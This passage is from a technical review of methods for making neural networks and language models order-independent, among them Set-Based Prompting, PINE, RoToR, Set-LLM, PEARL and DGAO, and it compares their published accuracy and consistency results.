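For 2, 5 and 11, the squared differences are 9, 36 and 81. Each appears twice in the sum, which gives 252/18 = 14 again. A network that takes pairs as input can therefore use a very simple ρ. Murphy and colleagues trained networks to predict the variance of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99. This variance averages about 750. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error with a linear ρ and with a ρ that has a hidden layer of 100 units.

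| Elements read together | Linear ρ | Larger ρ |
|---|---|---|
| One (Deep Sets) | 119 | 2.0 |
| Two | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Three | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| All ten, in 20 random orders | 1.2 | 0.4 |

With a linear ρ, Deep Sets fails because the network cannot square the sum. With a larger ρ, it does better than networks that read two or three elements together. Murphy and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties, since those networks, though more flexible, also did worse on their training data.

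The model in the last row had the smallest error on this task, even though it isn't exactly invariant. It is a recurrent network that trained on one random order at a time and averaged its outputs over 20 random orders when tested.

### Expressive power and recent use

Deep Sets can in principle represent what the Set Transformer can, so the remaining question is how large the networks must be. Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, compare how the number of weights grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For n elements with d numbers each, Deep Sets, transformers without positions and ordinary networks all need about

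$$(1/\epsilon)^{nd/2\alpha}$$

weights, where α measures the smoothness of the target function. If α is 1, halving the error takes about four times as many weights for four single numbers and 32 times as many for ten.

By this measure, building in the symmetry doesn't make a network less expressive, but it doesn't reduce the number of weights needed either. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the benefits may be that such networks need less data and are easier to train. Their formula ignores constant factors, which can be large. They cite Zweig and Bruna, who found functions for which networks that process elements separately must be exponentially larger than networks that process pairs.

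The choice of pooling also limits what a network can compute. *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks* (Tokar and Sanner, 2026) replaces the fixed sum or maximum with a learned kind of average, which can imitate an ordinary average or come close to a maximum. This design outperformed existing set networks on a range of tests, but its error on functions that depend on a sum can grow with the size of the set. An average can't distinguish {2, 5} from {2, 2, 5, 5}. Softmax attention can't either, because its weights add up to one. A designer who needs the count has to supply it separately.

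Set networks are still used for scientific data. *STAR-XPC* (2026) represents a polymer composite as a set of up to 11 vectors and uses a Set Transformer with three million weights to predict what share of X-ray energy passes through the composite.

### What the guarantee covers

A network that is permutation-invariant by construction gives the same output for every input order, whatever its weights, up to rounding errors. Its flip rate is therefore zero, and its worst-order accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy.

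Invariance does not guarantee accuracy. All four networks in the character-counting test were invariant, but even the best was wrong 40% of the time. Invariance also does not protect against changes in content. If "Paris" becomes "the city of Paris", the network receives a different set and may give a different answer. A seller may therefore still gain from rewording a product description, even when being listed first no longer helps.

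### Why a set network can't simply replace a language model

A network that treats the words of an option as a set must give "Budapest is larger than Paris" and "Paris is larger than Budapest" the same score. Treating the whole prompt as a set of tokens loses even more information. Four options of five tokens each can be ordered in 24 ways if every option stays intact, but their 20 tokens can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and the network could not distinguish between any of them.

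A network for answer options therefore has to read the words within each option in order while treating the options themselves as a set. Deep Sets allows this, because φ can be any network, including a language model that reads the question and one option. But φ reduces each option to a single vector before the network compares the options, so details that matter only in comparison may be lost. A Set Transformer that receives one vector per option has the same problem.

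Removing the position encoding and causal mask from a trained language model doesn't work either. The model would lose the word order it needs within the question and each option, and its weights were trained with the encoding and mask in place. It also writes its reply one token at a time, and the order of those tokens matters.

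## Can a trained model be made order-independent without retraining?

A less drastic change hides only the order of the elements and keeps the causal mask and position encoding within each one. Developers can apply it to a trained model without altering its weights.

### Masks and positions for a seven-word prompt

McIlroy-Young and colleagues call their method Set-Based Prompting. They illustrate it with the prompt "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", in which "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown" are two unordered phrases. For simplicity, each word is one token. Each mask row below has one digit per word of the prompt. A 1 means the word on the left can attend to that word, and a 0 means it can't.

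| Word | Ordinary position | Ordinary mask | New position | New mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1000000 | 1 | 1000000 |
| aptly | 2 | 1100000 | 2 | 1100000 |
| quick | 3 | 1110000 | 3 | 1110000 |
| light | 4 | 1111000 | 2 | 1001000 |
| reddy | 5 | 1111100 | 3 | 1001100 |
| brown | 6 | 1111110 | 4 | 1001110 |
| fox | 7 | 1111111 | 5 | 1111111 |

Under the new scheme, both phrases start at position 2, and neither can attend to the other. "Fox" still attends to all seven words, and its position comes right after the end of the longer phrase. Swapping the phrases doesn't change any word's position or which words it attends to.

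The proof of order independence considers three locations for a token:

- A token before the phrases can't attend to anything later, so their order can't affect it.
- A token inside a phrase attends to the text before the phrases and to its own phrase up to that point. Neither these tokens nor their positions change when the phrases move.
- A token after the phrases attends to all of them. Moving a phrase reorders the terms of the attention sum, but each term keeps its content and position, so the total stays the same.

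If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order, the vectors leaving it don't either, and this holds through the last layer. The reply continues at positions 6, 7 and so on, so it is also order-independent if the program always picks the most probable token. One run therefore gives the result for all n! orders, apart from rounding errors.

Both changes are necessary. The position numbers would still show which phrase came first if only the mask changed, and if only the positions changed, the second phrase could still attend to the first while the first could not attend to the second. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested each change alone on 20 MMLU subjects, in normal and reversed order. Changing the mask reduced the variation much more than changing the positions, though the effect differed between models.

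However, invariance doesn't require completely separating the phrases. With shared positions, a word could attend to every word in either phrase whose position number is no higher than its own. "Reddy" would then attend to two words at position 2 and two at position 3. McIlroy-Young and colleagues block attention between the phrases because such inputs never occur in training.

### How much accuracy does isolation cost?

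McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and on MMLU. They put the answer options in quotation marks instead of lettering them. On CommonsenseQA, they measured the share of questions each model got right with the options in both normal and reversed order, and the share it got right in at least one of those orders. Accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell between these two shares for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. This test is lenient because a model's accuracy in either order alone always lies in that range.

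A stricter test ran some of the models on MMLU in all 24 orders. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order. Llama 3 did about as well as under its worst order. (Each order here applied to the whole benchmark, so this is a milder standard than worst-order accuracy.)

The loss in accuracy could occur because the model does less computation, processes each option without reference to the others, or is given an unfamiliar input format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, raised accuracy by training on prompts in this format, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters.

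In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a smaller loss of accuracy for a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used the same mask and positions, which they call "tree attention" because the options branch off from a shared question. Applying it without retraining lowered average accuracy over seven datasets from 67.9% to 66.8%, but raised the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order from 57.5% to 66.8%. The median response time on ten-option questions rose only from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds. This model scores options and never writes text, so isolating the options from each other may harm it less. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) isolates a recommender's candidates in a similar way.

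Isolating groups of elements, rather than every element, is a compromise. McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid an answer in one of ten documents and isolated either all ten or groups of them. A limited number of groups worked best, but grouping guarantees the same output only when whole groups are reordered. Ten documents can appear in 3,628,800 orders. If they are split into five groups of two, the groups can be reordered in 120 ways without changing the output, so up to 30,240 different outputs are still possible.

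Numbering the elements removes the guarantee of order-independence, because the numbers put the order back into the text. However, adding numbers to the MMLU options raised accuracy in every order.

### Parallel Context Windows

Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022) used a similar method earlier, in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, to let models use more text than their context window (the longest input they can process) normally allows. They split the text into windows that can't attend to each other and reused the same positions in each. The question's positions follow those of the longest window, and the question attends to all the windows. If a model has 2,048 positions and the question takes 48, three windows hold 6,000 tokens of context instead of 2,000.

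Swapping whole windows doesn't affect the output, but swapping examples within a window or moving an example to another window can. The method guarantees order-independence only when each window contains one example.

With three windows, a model can use three times as many worked examples. The largest model Ratner and colleagues tested, with 178 billion parameters, improved from 55.3% to 70.9% at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, object that the two scores come from different numbers of examples. They ran the model on each window separately and combined the predictions. On the same task, Llama 7B scored 46.6% with this method, 46.7% with parallel windows and 41.8% with one ordinary prompt. The first two methods also scored nearly the same on most other classification tasks, so parallel windows seemed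 to add little beyond combining separate predictions.

Performance fell more on tasks that required written reasoning. Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B three worked examples of questions that require combining facts. It answered 23.0% of new questions correctly when the examples formed one sequence, but only 3.3% when each example had its own window. Splitting 18 examples into three windows reduced accuracy much less, from 24.6% to 22.8%. The model misread questions and drew false inferences more often with parallel windows.

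### Letting the documents attend to each other

Isolation can remove useful information. Suppose one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. Under isolation, only the tokens after both documents can connect the two facts. Wang and colleagues developed PINE from their account of the mask and RoPE. It lets every document attend to every other. Attention within each document remains causal, which preserves word order.

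The documents still need positions, and these can't come from the prompt. PINE derives them from the contents. For each pair of documents, it computes the attention weights that their tokens would have without position encoding. If $s_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ in document $D_1$ would give token $j$ in $D_2$, the importance of $D_2$ to $D_1$ is

$$I(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_1}\sum_{j\in D_2}s_{ij},$$

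where $|D_2|$ is the number of tokens in $D_2$. Dividing by it keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they are long.

The document whose vectors are being updated then gets the last positions, and the others come before it, with the most important one closest to it. Wang and colleagues give an example with one instruction token at position 1, three documents of two tokens each, and a final token at position 8.

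| Attending from | Positions of document 1 | Positions of document 2 | Positions of document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 6–7 | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Document 2 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 4–5 |
| Document 3 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Final token | 2–3 | 6–7 | 4–5 |

For document 1, document 2 is more important than document 3, so PINE places document 2 closer to it. For the final token, document 2 is the most important and document 1 the least. PINE repeats this ordering in every layer and for every attention head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer.

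The invariance argument again goes layer by layer. The first layer receives word vectors that don't depend on the order of the documents. The importance scores depend only on these vectors, and the new positions depend only on the scores, so the layer's output doesn't depend on the original order either. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

#### Results on judging and retrieval

On RewardBench, a judge model has to choose the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary models with the better answer placed first, second or at random. These are the models' accuracies on the reasoning questions.

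| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random place | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with random placement and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But random placement should score about midway between the first two columns, and for both Llama models it scored below both. Compared with the midpoint, PINE added almost nothing for Llama 3 8B and about 4 to 6 points for three other models. It scored below the midpoint for Qwen1.5 72B, which Wang and colleagues suspect was poorly trained.

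Connecting the answers clearly worked better than isolating them. Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% on the same reasoning questions when Parallel Context Windows kept the answers separate, which is not far above guessing.

In retrieval, PINE matched the ordinary model's average more closely. With Llama 3 70B, it scored 1.2 points higher with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20, but it avoided the ordinary model's losses when the answer was in a bad position. Most of the benefit came from the two-way attention. Keeping the documents' original positions in the prompt lowered the score by only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20, but order-independence was no longer guaranteed.

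PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run to judge two answers, and about eight times as long with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues hadn't optimized the code, so it could be made faster.

#### What happens when scores tie?

PINE's proof assumes that the importance scores fully determine the order of the documents. If the program keeps tied documents in prompt order, the output can depend on prompt order again.

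Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that ties are common. Without position encoding, the scores fall in a narrow range, and the 16-bit numbers that many models use can't always represent the differences between them. With 30 documents, only 17.3 scores were distinct on average. Higher precision would separate scores that differ slightly, and breaking the remaining ties by the documents' text would restore the guarantee. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed rule based on item identifiers for the same purpose.

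### One order arranged in a circle

Yoon and colleagues avoid importance scores altogether. Their method, RoToR, sorts the elements once by content, for instance in lexical order, which resembles alphabetical order but uses the numbers that stand for tokens. It then arranges the sorted list in a circle. When an element attends to the others, the circle turns until that element is last. For the four cities in alphabetical order, the arrangements are:

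| Attending from | Order of positions |
|---|---|
| Budapest | Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich, Budapest |
| Heidelberg | Paris, Zurich, Budapest, Heidelberg |
| Paris | Zurich, Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris |
| Zurich | Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich |
| Text after the list | Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich |

RoToR lets every element attend to every other, as PINE does, but it keeps the positions the same across layers and attention heads and uses one arrangement for all the text after the list. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is closer to what the model was trained on. The model also predicted text slightly better with RoToR than with PINE. Only identical elements can tie in the ordering, and swapping those doesn't change the input.

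The comparison used the *Lost in the Middle* questions, Llama 3.1 8B, and documents without numbers. The table gives accuracy averaged over several positions of the document that contains the answer.

| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| Parallel Context Windows | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5% | 26.3% | 14.1% |
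| PINE | 58.8% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| RoToR | 61.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% |

The methods that isolate documents did worse as the list grew, while RoToR's performance fell only slightly. An ordinary model can still beat RoToR when the documents happen to be in a favorable order. With 20 documents, an ordinary Qwen1.5 7B model scored 72.5% when the answer was in the first document, compared with about 63% for RoToR. It scored only 56.0% to 58.5% when the answer was at the other positions.

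RoToR's results also vary slightly with the answer's position. With RoToR and 20 documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4% when the answer came first and 59.6% to 59.8% elsewhere. Set-Based Prompting scored 26.3% at all five positions. Ties can't explain RoToR's variation, because Yoon and colleagues found none. Rounding errors may contribute, but a gap of 1.8 points suggests that the implementation isn't fully invariant.

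Numbering the documents made RoToR's accuracy vary much more with the position of the answer. With 30 documents, accuracy ranged from 56.2% to 64.6% with numbers, compared with 59.0% to 59.5% without them.

RoToR took 43% less time than PINE with 30 documents, but it still added about 15 times the computation of an ordinary run. With the same computation, a program could sort the documents and average the model's outputs over 16 fixed shuffles of the sorted list, and the result would not depend on the documents' original order either. RoToR is more attractive for long replies because they are hard to average.

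Sorting the prompt and running the ordinary model once takes even less compute and gives the same guarantee. This would be an informative baseline for RoToR, because any advantage RoToR had over it would have to come from two-way attention. Both methods are also sensitive to small changes in wording because they rely on sorting.

### Inputs that aren't purely sets

Some MMLU questions include options such as "none of the above", whose position matters. To handle these, Yoon and colleagues propose selective routing, which runs both the ordinary model and the invariant one and takes the more confident answer after adding 0.2 to the ordinary model's confidence. For example, if the ordinary model's confidence is 0.50 and the invariant model's is 0.65, the ordinary model's answer is chosen because its adjusted confidence is 0.70.

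| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Published order | Average of the other 23 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68.3% | 65.5% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 31.1% | 31.6% |
| PINE | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| RoToR | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| RoToR with selective routing | 68.5% | 65.7% |

Routing improved on the ordinary model by only 0.2 points. It also loses the guarantee of order-independence, because the ordinary model's answer and confidence both depend on order. A rule that picked the correct answer whenever either of the two was correct would average 72.7% over the other 23 orders, so a better routing rule could gain more.

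PINE beat RoToR in this test, although the two were close when RoToR sorted by word frequency instead. Set-Based Prompting did far worse than in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' own MMLU tests. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues asked the model for a letter, while McIlroy-Young and colleagues scored the text of each option. The isolating methods' results still changed with the order because moving an option gave it a new letter.

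A program can place "none of the above" after the unordered part, which avoids routing and keeps the guarantee of order independence. Options such as "both A and B" need a more complex structure, and Yoon and colleagues note that current methods support only one unordered block between two pieces of ordinary text.

### Choosing between isolation and connection

| Method | Guarantee | Attention between elements | Departure from training | Cost for the same text |
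|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Based Prompting | Any order of the elements | None | Shared positions, missing attention | Slightly below an ordinary run |
| Parallel Context Windows | Any order of whole windows | None | Shared positions, missing attention | Below an ordinary run |
| PINE | Any order, unless scores tie | Two-way | Positions vary by element, layer and head | 2 to 8 times the running time |
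| RoToR | Any order, by design | Two-way | Positions vary by element | Less than PINE, but high for long lists |
| RoToR with selective routing | None | Two-way in one of two runs | As RoToR in one run | RoToR plus an ordinary run |

Isolation is reasonable when each element makes sense alone and the model only has to score or classify, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. Two-way attention is safer when the model has to compare elements or combine facts from them. However, the tests of PINE and RoToR used models from 2024 or earlier.

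All these methods require access to the model's internals, so a developer who can only send text to a commercial model has to sort the elements or combine the outputs of several runs. Set-Based Prompting needs the least access, because standard software for Llama and Mistral models already accepts a custom mask and custom positions. PINE and RoToR change the attention computation itself. Liu and colleagues point out that models with linear or hybrid attention, which replace some or all of the standard attention layers, need their own version of tree attention. If such a layer mixes neighbouring tokens across the boundary between two elements, the model becomes sensitive to their order again, whatever mask the other layers use.

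## What does training for order independence achieve?

A developer who can train a model can change its attention mask and positions, as the methods above do, and let the weights adapt. Another option is to keep the ordinary network and train it to give the same answer for many orderings of the input. The changed network is provably order-independent for any weights, even on untested inputs. Training the ordinary network gives no such guarantee, so its answer to a new question may still depend on order even if it answered every training question consistently.

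Training can bring an ordinary network close to order independence, but only tests can support a claim that it has done so. Zhu and colleagues came close with a small transformer trained on exchangeable data. Designs with built-in order independence guarantee it, but someone has to mark which parts of the prompt form a set, whereas a model that has learned to ignore order can work with plain text.

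### Set-LLM's four changes

Egressy and Stühmer convert a trained language model into a Set-LLM in four steps:

1. Remove the position encoding by giving every token position 0.
2. Replace the causal mask with a prefix mask, which lets all tokens in the prompt attend to each other. Only the reply stays causal.
3. Number the tokens again, but start every element of a set at the same position.
4. Block attention between different elements of the same set.

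After the second step, the model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The last two steps restore word order within each element and the order of the prompt's main parts.

Suppose the question about France takes positions 0 to 5, Budapest and Heidelberg are two tokens each, and Paris and Zurich are one token each. Every city then starts at position 6, and the text after the list starts at position 12, as it would in an ordinary prompt.

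The fourth step, blocking attention between the facts, is necessary because without it the network can't tell which adjective belongs to which city. Suppose one person thinks "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another thinks "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If both facts start at position 8, both cities are at 8 and both adjectives at 10. With a prefix mask, every token also attends to all the others. The network then receives the same tokens at the same positions with the same connections for both people, so it must give them the same travel advice. When attention between the facts is blocked, "great" can attend only to the city in its own fact.

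The elements can still influence each other indirectly. Tokens in the question attend to all the options, and in the next layer the options attend to the question. This can't happen in Set-Based Prompting, because text before the elements can't attend to them.

### The theorem

Let $P$ reorder the tokens by moving whole elements within their sets. Each token keeps its position number, so the token vectors change from $X$ to $PX$. Egressy and Stühmer show that the mask then changes from $M$ to $PMP^\top$, so each token can attend to the same tokens as before. Within the prompt, the mask depends only on whether two tokens belong to the same element, to different elements of one set or to different parts, and moving whole elements does not change this.

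The rest follows the proof for attention without positions, and gives

$$\text{Attn}(PX;\,PMP^\top)=P\,\text{Attn}(X;\,M).$$

The layer is therefore equivariant and, as with Set-Based Prompting, the reply doesn't depend on the order of the elements.

A second theorem covers prompts without sets. For these, Set-LLM uses ordinary positions and a prefix mask. The original model used a causal mask, so it needs training to process even plain text with the prefix mask.

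### Accuracy with the same training

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the 1,119 training questions of ARC-Challenge. They first trained some versions on about 10,000 instruction-following examples. The table shows average accuracy over all orders, with worst-order accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Fine-tuning only | With extra training first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% (23.7%) | 56.3% (26.9%) |
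| Prefix mask, ordinary positions | 57.6% (27.5%) | 61.3% (34.5%) |
| Prefix mask, shared positions | 51.3% (51.3%) | 56.5% (56.5%) |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% (57.8%) | 65.0% (65.0%) |

Part of the gap between 55.2% and 65.0% comes from extra training. With the same training, Set-LLM's advantage in average accuracy is 2.6 points without the extra examples and 8.7 points with them. The prefix mask accounts for much of this advantage, since it raised accuracy even with ordinary positions. The remaining difference between the last two rows suggests that confusing the elements lowers accuracy.

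With the extra training, the ordinary model scored about 60% when its answer was chosen by majority vote over all 24 input orders. Evaluation took 8,621 seconds with the vote, 365 with Set-LLM and 358 with a single run of the ordinary model.

Average accuracy improved less for stronger models. With the extra training, it rose by 5.7 points for a 1B Llama model and 1.1 points for an 8B one, and fell by 0.1 points for Gemma 7B. Worst-order accuracy still rose by 19 to 20 points for the two largest models. Across 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary network in 18 and higher accuracy than the majority vote in 16. On ARC-Challenge, the majority vote was more accurate for the three largest models.

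Set-LLM's guarantee of order independence holds on any dataset, but its accuracy may not carry over to new ones. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B on each of the four datasets and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. After training on ARC-Challenge, it scored 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, while the ordinary network averaged 57.6% and scored 35.7% in the worst order.

These figures come from the May 2025 version of the paper, which tests only multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer add tasks with several documents as a use for the design in the abstract of the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

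### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

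Reordering the elements can change the order in which each attention step adds numbers, and so how the sums are rounded. These rounding differences build up over the layers and can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Egressy and Stühmer therefore trained their models in bfloat16 but evaluated them in a 32-bit format, whose rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer. They saw no inconsistencies, though a sufficiently close tie could still cause one.

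Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on 75 visual questions, each with four options presented in all 24 orders. They compared the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with a version in which the options share positions and do not attend to each other.

| Network | Arithmetic | Questions with the same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16-bit | 49.3% |
| Ordinary | 32-bit | 48.0% |
| Shared positions, blocked attention | 16-bit | 93.3% |
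| Shared positions, blocked attention | 32-bit | 100% |
| Shared positions, blocked attention | 16-bit, additions in a fixed order | 100% |

Higher precision didn't reduce the ordinary network's order dependence, because rounding doesn't cause it. For the changed network, rounding explains why the answers to five questions still flipped. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities still differed slightly between orders. Only doing the additions in a fixed order, based on the options' content, made them identical.

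A program could achieve the same thing by sorting the elements before running an invariant network. Sorting would affect only rounding, so a change in wording that rearranged the list would not cause large jumps in the output.

### Shared positions with distillation

Cheng and colleagues apply the positions and mask of Set-Based Prompting to models that read images, then train the models to recover the lost accuracy. The elements treated as unordered can be answer options, images or worked examples, or they can be an image and the question about it.

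Blocking attention between an image and its question lowered a Qwen model's average accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of general visual questions, from 79.3% to 56.5%. Letting them attend to each other in both directions raised it to 79.9% without any training. Two-way attention between elements doesn't necessarily bring back the confusion between "great" and "awful", because attention within each element is still causal. "Paris" can attend to the adjective in the other fact but not to the later one in its own, so the network can still distinguish the two people's prompts.

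Training uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities:

1. The original model, the teacher, reads each training question in its original order and gives a probability for each option.
2. A copy with shared positions and the new mask, the student, reads the same question.
3. Training adjusts a small set of added weights in the student's attention layers until its probabilities resemble the teacher's.

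The teacher has position biases, but the student gets no information about the order of the options. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, the biases should mostly act as noise. The student trains on only about 1,600 questions, each in one order, so its consistency comes from the network's design rather than from training on different orders.

The proof of invariance assumes that each element keeps its vector, position and mask entries when the elements are reordered, that the arithmetic is exact, and that the program breaks ties by content. In normal 16-bit use, the trained models gave the same answer in every order on an average of 98.2% of items, up from 73.2% for the original models. The table shows average accuracy over eight tests, with worst-order accuracy in brackets. The fine-tuned version uses the same positions and masks but is trained on the correct answers.

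| Model | Original | Majority vote | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.1% (44.3%) | 56.9% | 54.5% (54.0%) | 56.4% (55.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 66.4% (56.6%) | 67.2% | 68.8% (67.9%) | 72.4% (71.6%) |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 66.3% (58.9%) | 65.8% | 66.3% (65.0%) | 69.7% (69.2%) |

Almost all of InternVL's average gain comes from one test of 153 questions that compare two books, on which it improved from 52.9% to 80.4%. In Cheng and colleagues' test with reordered answer options on A-OKVQA, average accuracy changed by +1.7, −2.0 and −0.4 points for the three models, while worst-order accuracy rose by 16, 5 and 8 points.

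The table also doesn't isolate the benefit of distillation over fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changed all the weights of the language model, while distillation trained only the small set of added weights.

### Training on many orders

The simplest way to train an ordinary network for order independence is to show it each question in several orders. Chu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), using eight orders of the worked examples or documents in each prompt. They compared it with fine-tuning on one order and with their own method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO). The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with its consistency in brackets. Consistency is the average share of the eight orders that produce the most common answer.

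| Dataset | One order | Eight orders | DGAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, documents | 58.7% (81.2%) | 56.3% (86.5%) | 62.5% (84.7%) |
| SQuAD v2, documents | 73.7% (89.0%) | 58.1% (82.6%) | 75.4% (89.6%) |
| GSM8K, worked examples | 22.9% (56.8%) | 14.4% (58.0%) | 23.2% (58.5%) |

Across three models and five datasets, training on eight orders raised consistency in 12 of 15 cases but lowered accuracy in 14. A model can become more consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. The extra orders may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy, because this training also showed the model each right answer eight times as often, which could encourage memorization.

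### PEARL's search for hard orders

Random orders may rarely include the ones that cause trouble. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to find them. For a prompt with worked examples $p$, a new question $x$ and the right answer $y$, the aim is roughly

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(p,x,y)}\Big[\max_\pi\,\ell(\theta;\pi p,x,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\ell$ is its loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 in two orders, and another has 0.7 in both. Ordinary training prefers the first model, with its average of 0.6. The worst-case objective prefers the second, because its highest loss is 0.7 rather than 1.0.

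Trying all n! orders at every training step would take too much computation, so the search network proposes one:

1. It turns each worked example into a vector and computes a table of scores, which estimate how much harder the task becomes if two examples trade places.
2. It makes all the scores positive, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one. For two examples, the table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) becomes one with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). This is a mixture of two thirds "keep the order" and one third "swap".
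3. It adds random noise and sharpens the table until it represents roughly a single order.

The language model learns to answer correctly when its examples come in the order the search network proposes, while the search network learns to propose orders that raise the model's loss. Training alternates between the two, and the developer discards the search network afterward. An extra term in the objective keeps the proposals close to real permutations instead of blends of several examples.

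Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. The table gives the average score over those four, followed in brackets by the score under the worst order for each prompt. The score measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a valid answer in different words can lose points.

| Worked examples | Ordinary training | Random shuffling | PEARL |
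|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 (49.4) | 57.5 (48.6) | 62.9 (56.4) |
| 3 | 57.8 (38.3) | 56.1 (39.7) | 63.1 (46.9) |
| 4 | 59.7 (30.6) | 57.7 (31.8) | 63.1 (39.6) |

PEARL improved both the average and the worst-order score in every row, while shuffling made little difference. Much of PEARL's improvement was a general gain in accuracy, since with four examples the gap between the average and the worst order shrank only from 29.1 to 23.5 points. The worst score still falls as examples are added, partly because the number of possible orders grows from 2 with two examples to 24 with four.

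On a much simpler task, predicting the values of linear functions, PEARL nearly closed the gap between average and worst-order error. Given three examples, a small GPT-2 model trained with PEARL had an average error of 0.86 and a worst-order error of 0.92, compared with 1.45 and 2.67 under ordinary training.

PEARL also helped with prompts longer than those used in training. After training with five examples per prompt, the worst-order score with 8 to 64 examples was 24 to 40% higher than with ordinary training. Nobody can test all 64! orders of 64 examples, so the true worst-case score for the longest prompts could be lower than the one measured.

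### Rewarding correct answers in every order

Chu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DGAO runs each question in eight orders and gives each answer the credit

$$A=\alpha\,(\bar r_{\text{question}}-\bar r_{\text{batch}})+(1-\alpha)\,(r-\bar r_{\text{question}}),$$

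where $\bar r_{\text{question}}$ is the average reward over the eight orders, and $\bar r_{\text{batch}}$ is the average over all the questions in a training step. The first term is meant to reward stable correct answers, and the second compares one answer with the model's others to the same question. DGAO then rescales the credits over the batch.

Chu and colleagues set α to 0.5, and at that value the question's average cancels:

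$$A=\tfrac12\,(r-\bar r_{\text{batch}}).$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all eight orders and another in only four, so the batch average is 0.75. Every correct answer gets a credit of 0.125 and every wrong answer gets −0.375, whichever question it belongs to. With this setting, DGAO therefore rewards correct answers and gives no separate bonus for stability. It can still make a model more stable, because the model gets the full reward only if it answers correctly in every sampled order.

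DGAO differs from GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer only with others in the same group. When all eight answers in a group are correct, GRPO gets no training signal from them, while DGAO reinforces them. In tests on two datasets, GRPO lowered consistency by about one point.

Compared with single-order fine-tuning, DGAO raised accuracy in all 15 cases, by up to 3.8 points. It also raised consistency in 14 cases, but the median gain in consistency was only 0.4 points. In a test with the Llama model, setting α to 1, which gives all eight answers to a question the same credit, lowered consistency on all five datasets.

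### Accuracy, remaining variation and cost

After training, all of these methods need only one run per answer. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the table doesn't rank the methods precisely.

| Method | Average accuracy | Remaining variation | Extra work | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight orders per question | Lower in 14 of 15 cases | Usually reduced | Eight times the training examples | 4 billion parameters |
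| PEARL | 3 to 6 points higher for Llama 3 8B | Still large with four examples | A search network during training | 13 billion |
| DGAO | Up to 3.8 points higher | Slightly reduced | Generating answers in eight orders during training | 14 billion |
| Set-LLM | Higher in 18 of 20 cases | None observed in 32-bit arithmetic | Retraining, higher precision in use | 8 billion |
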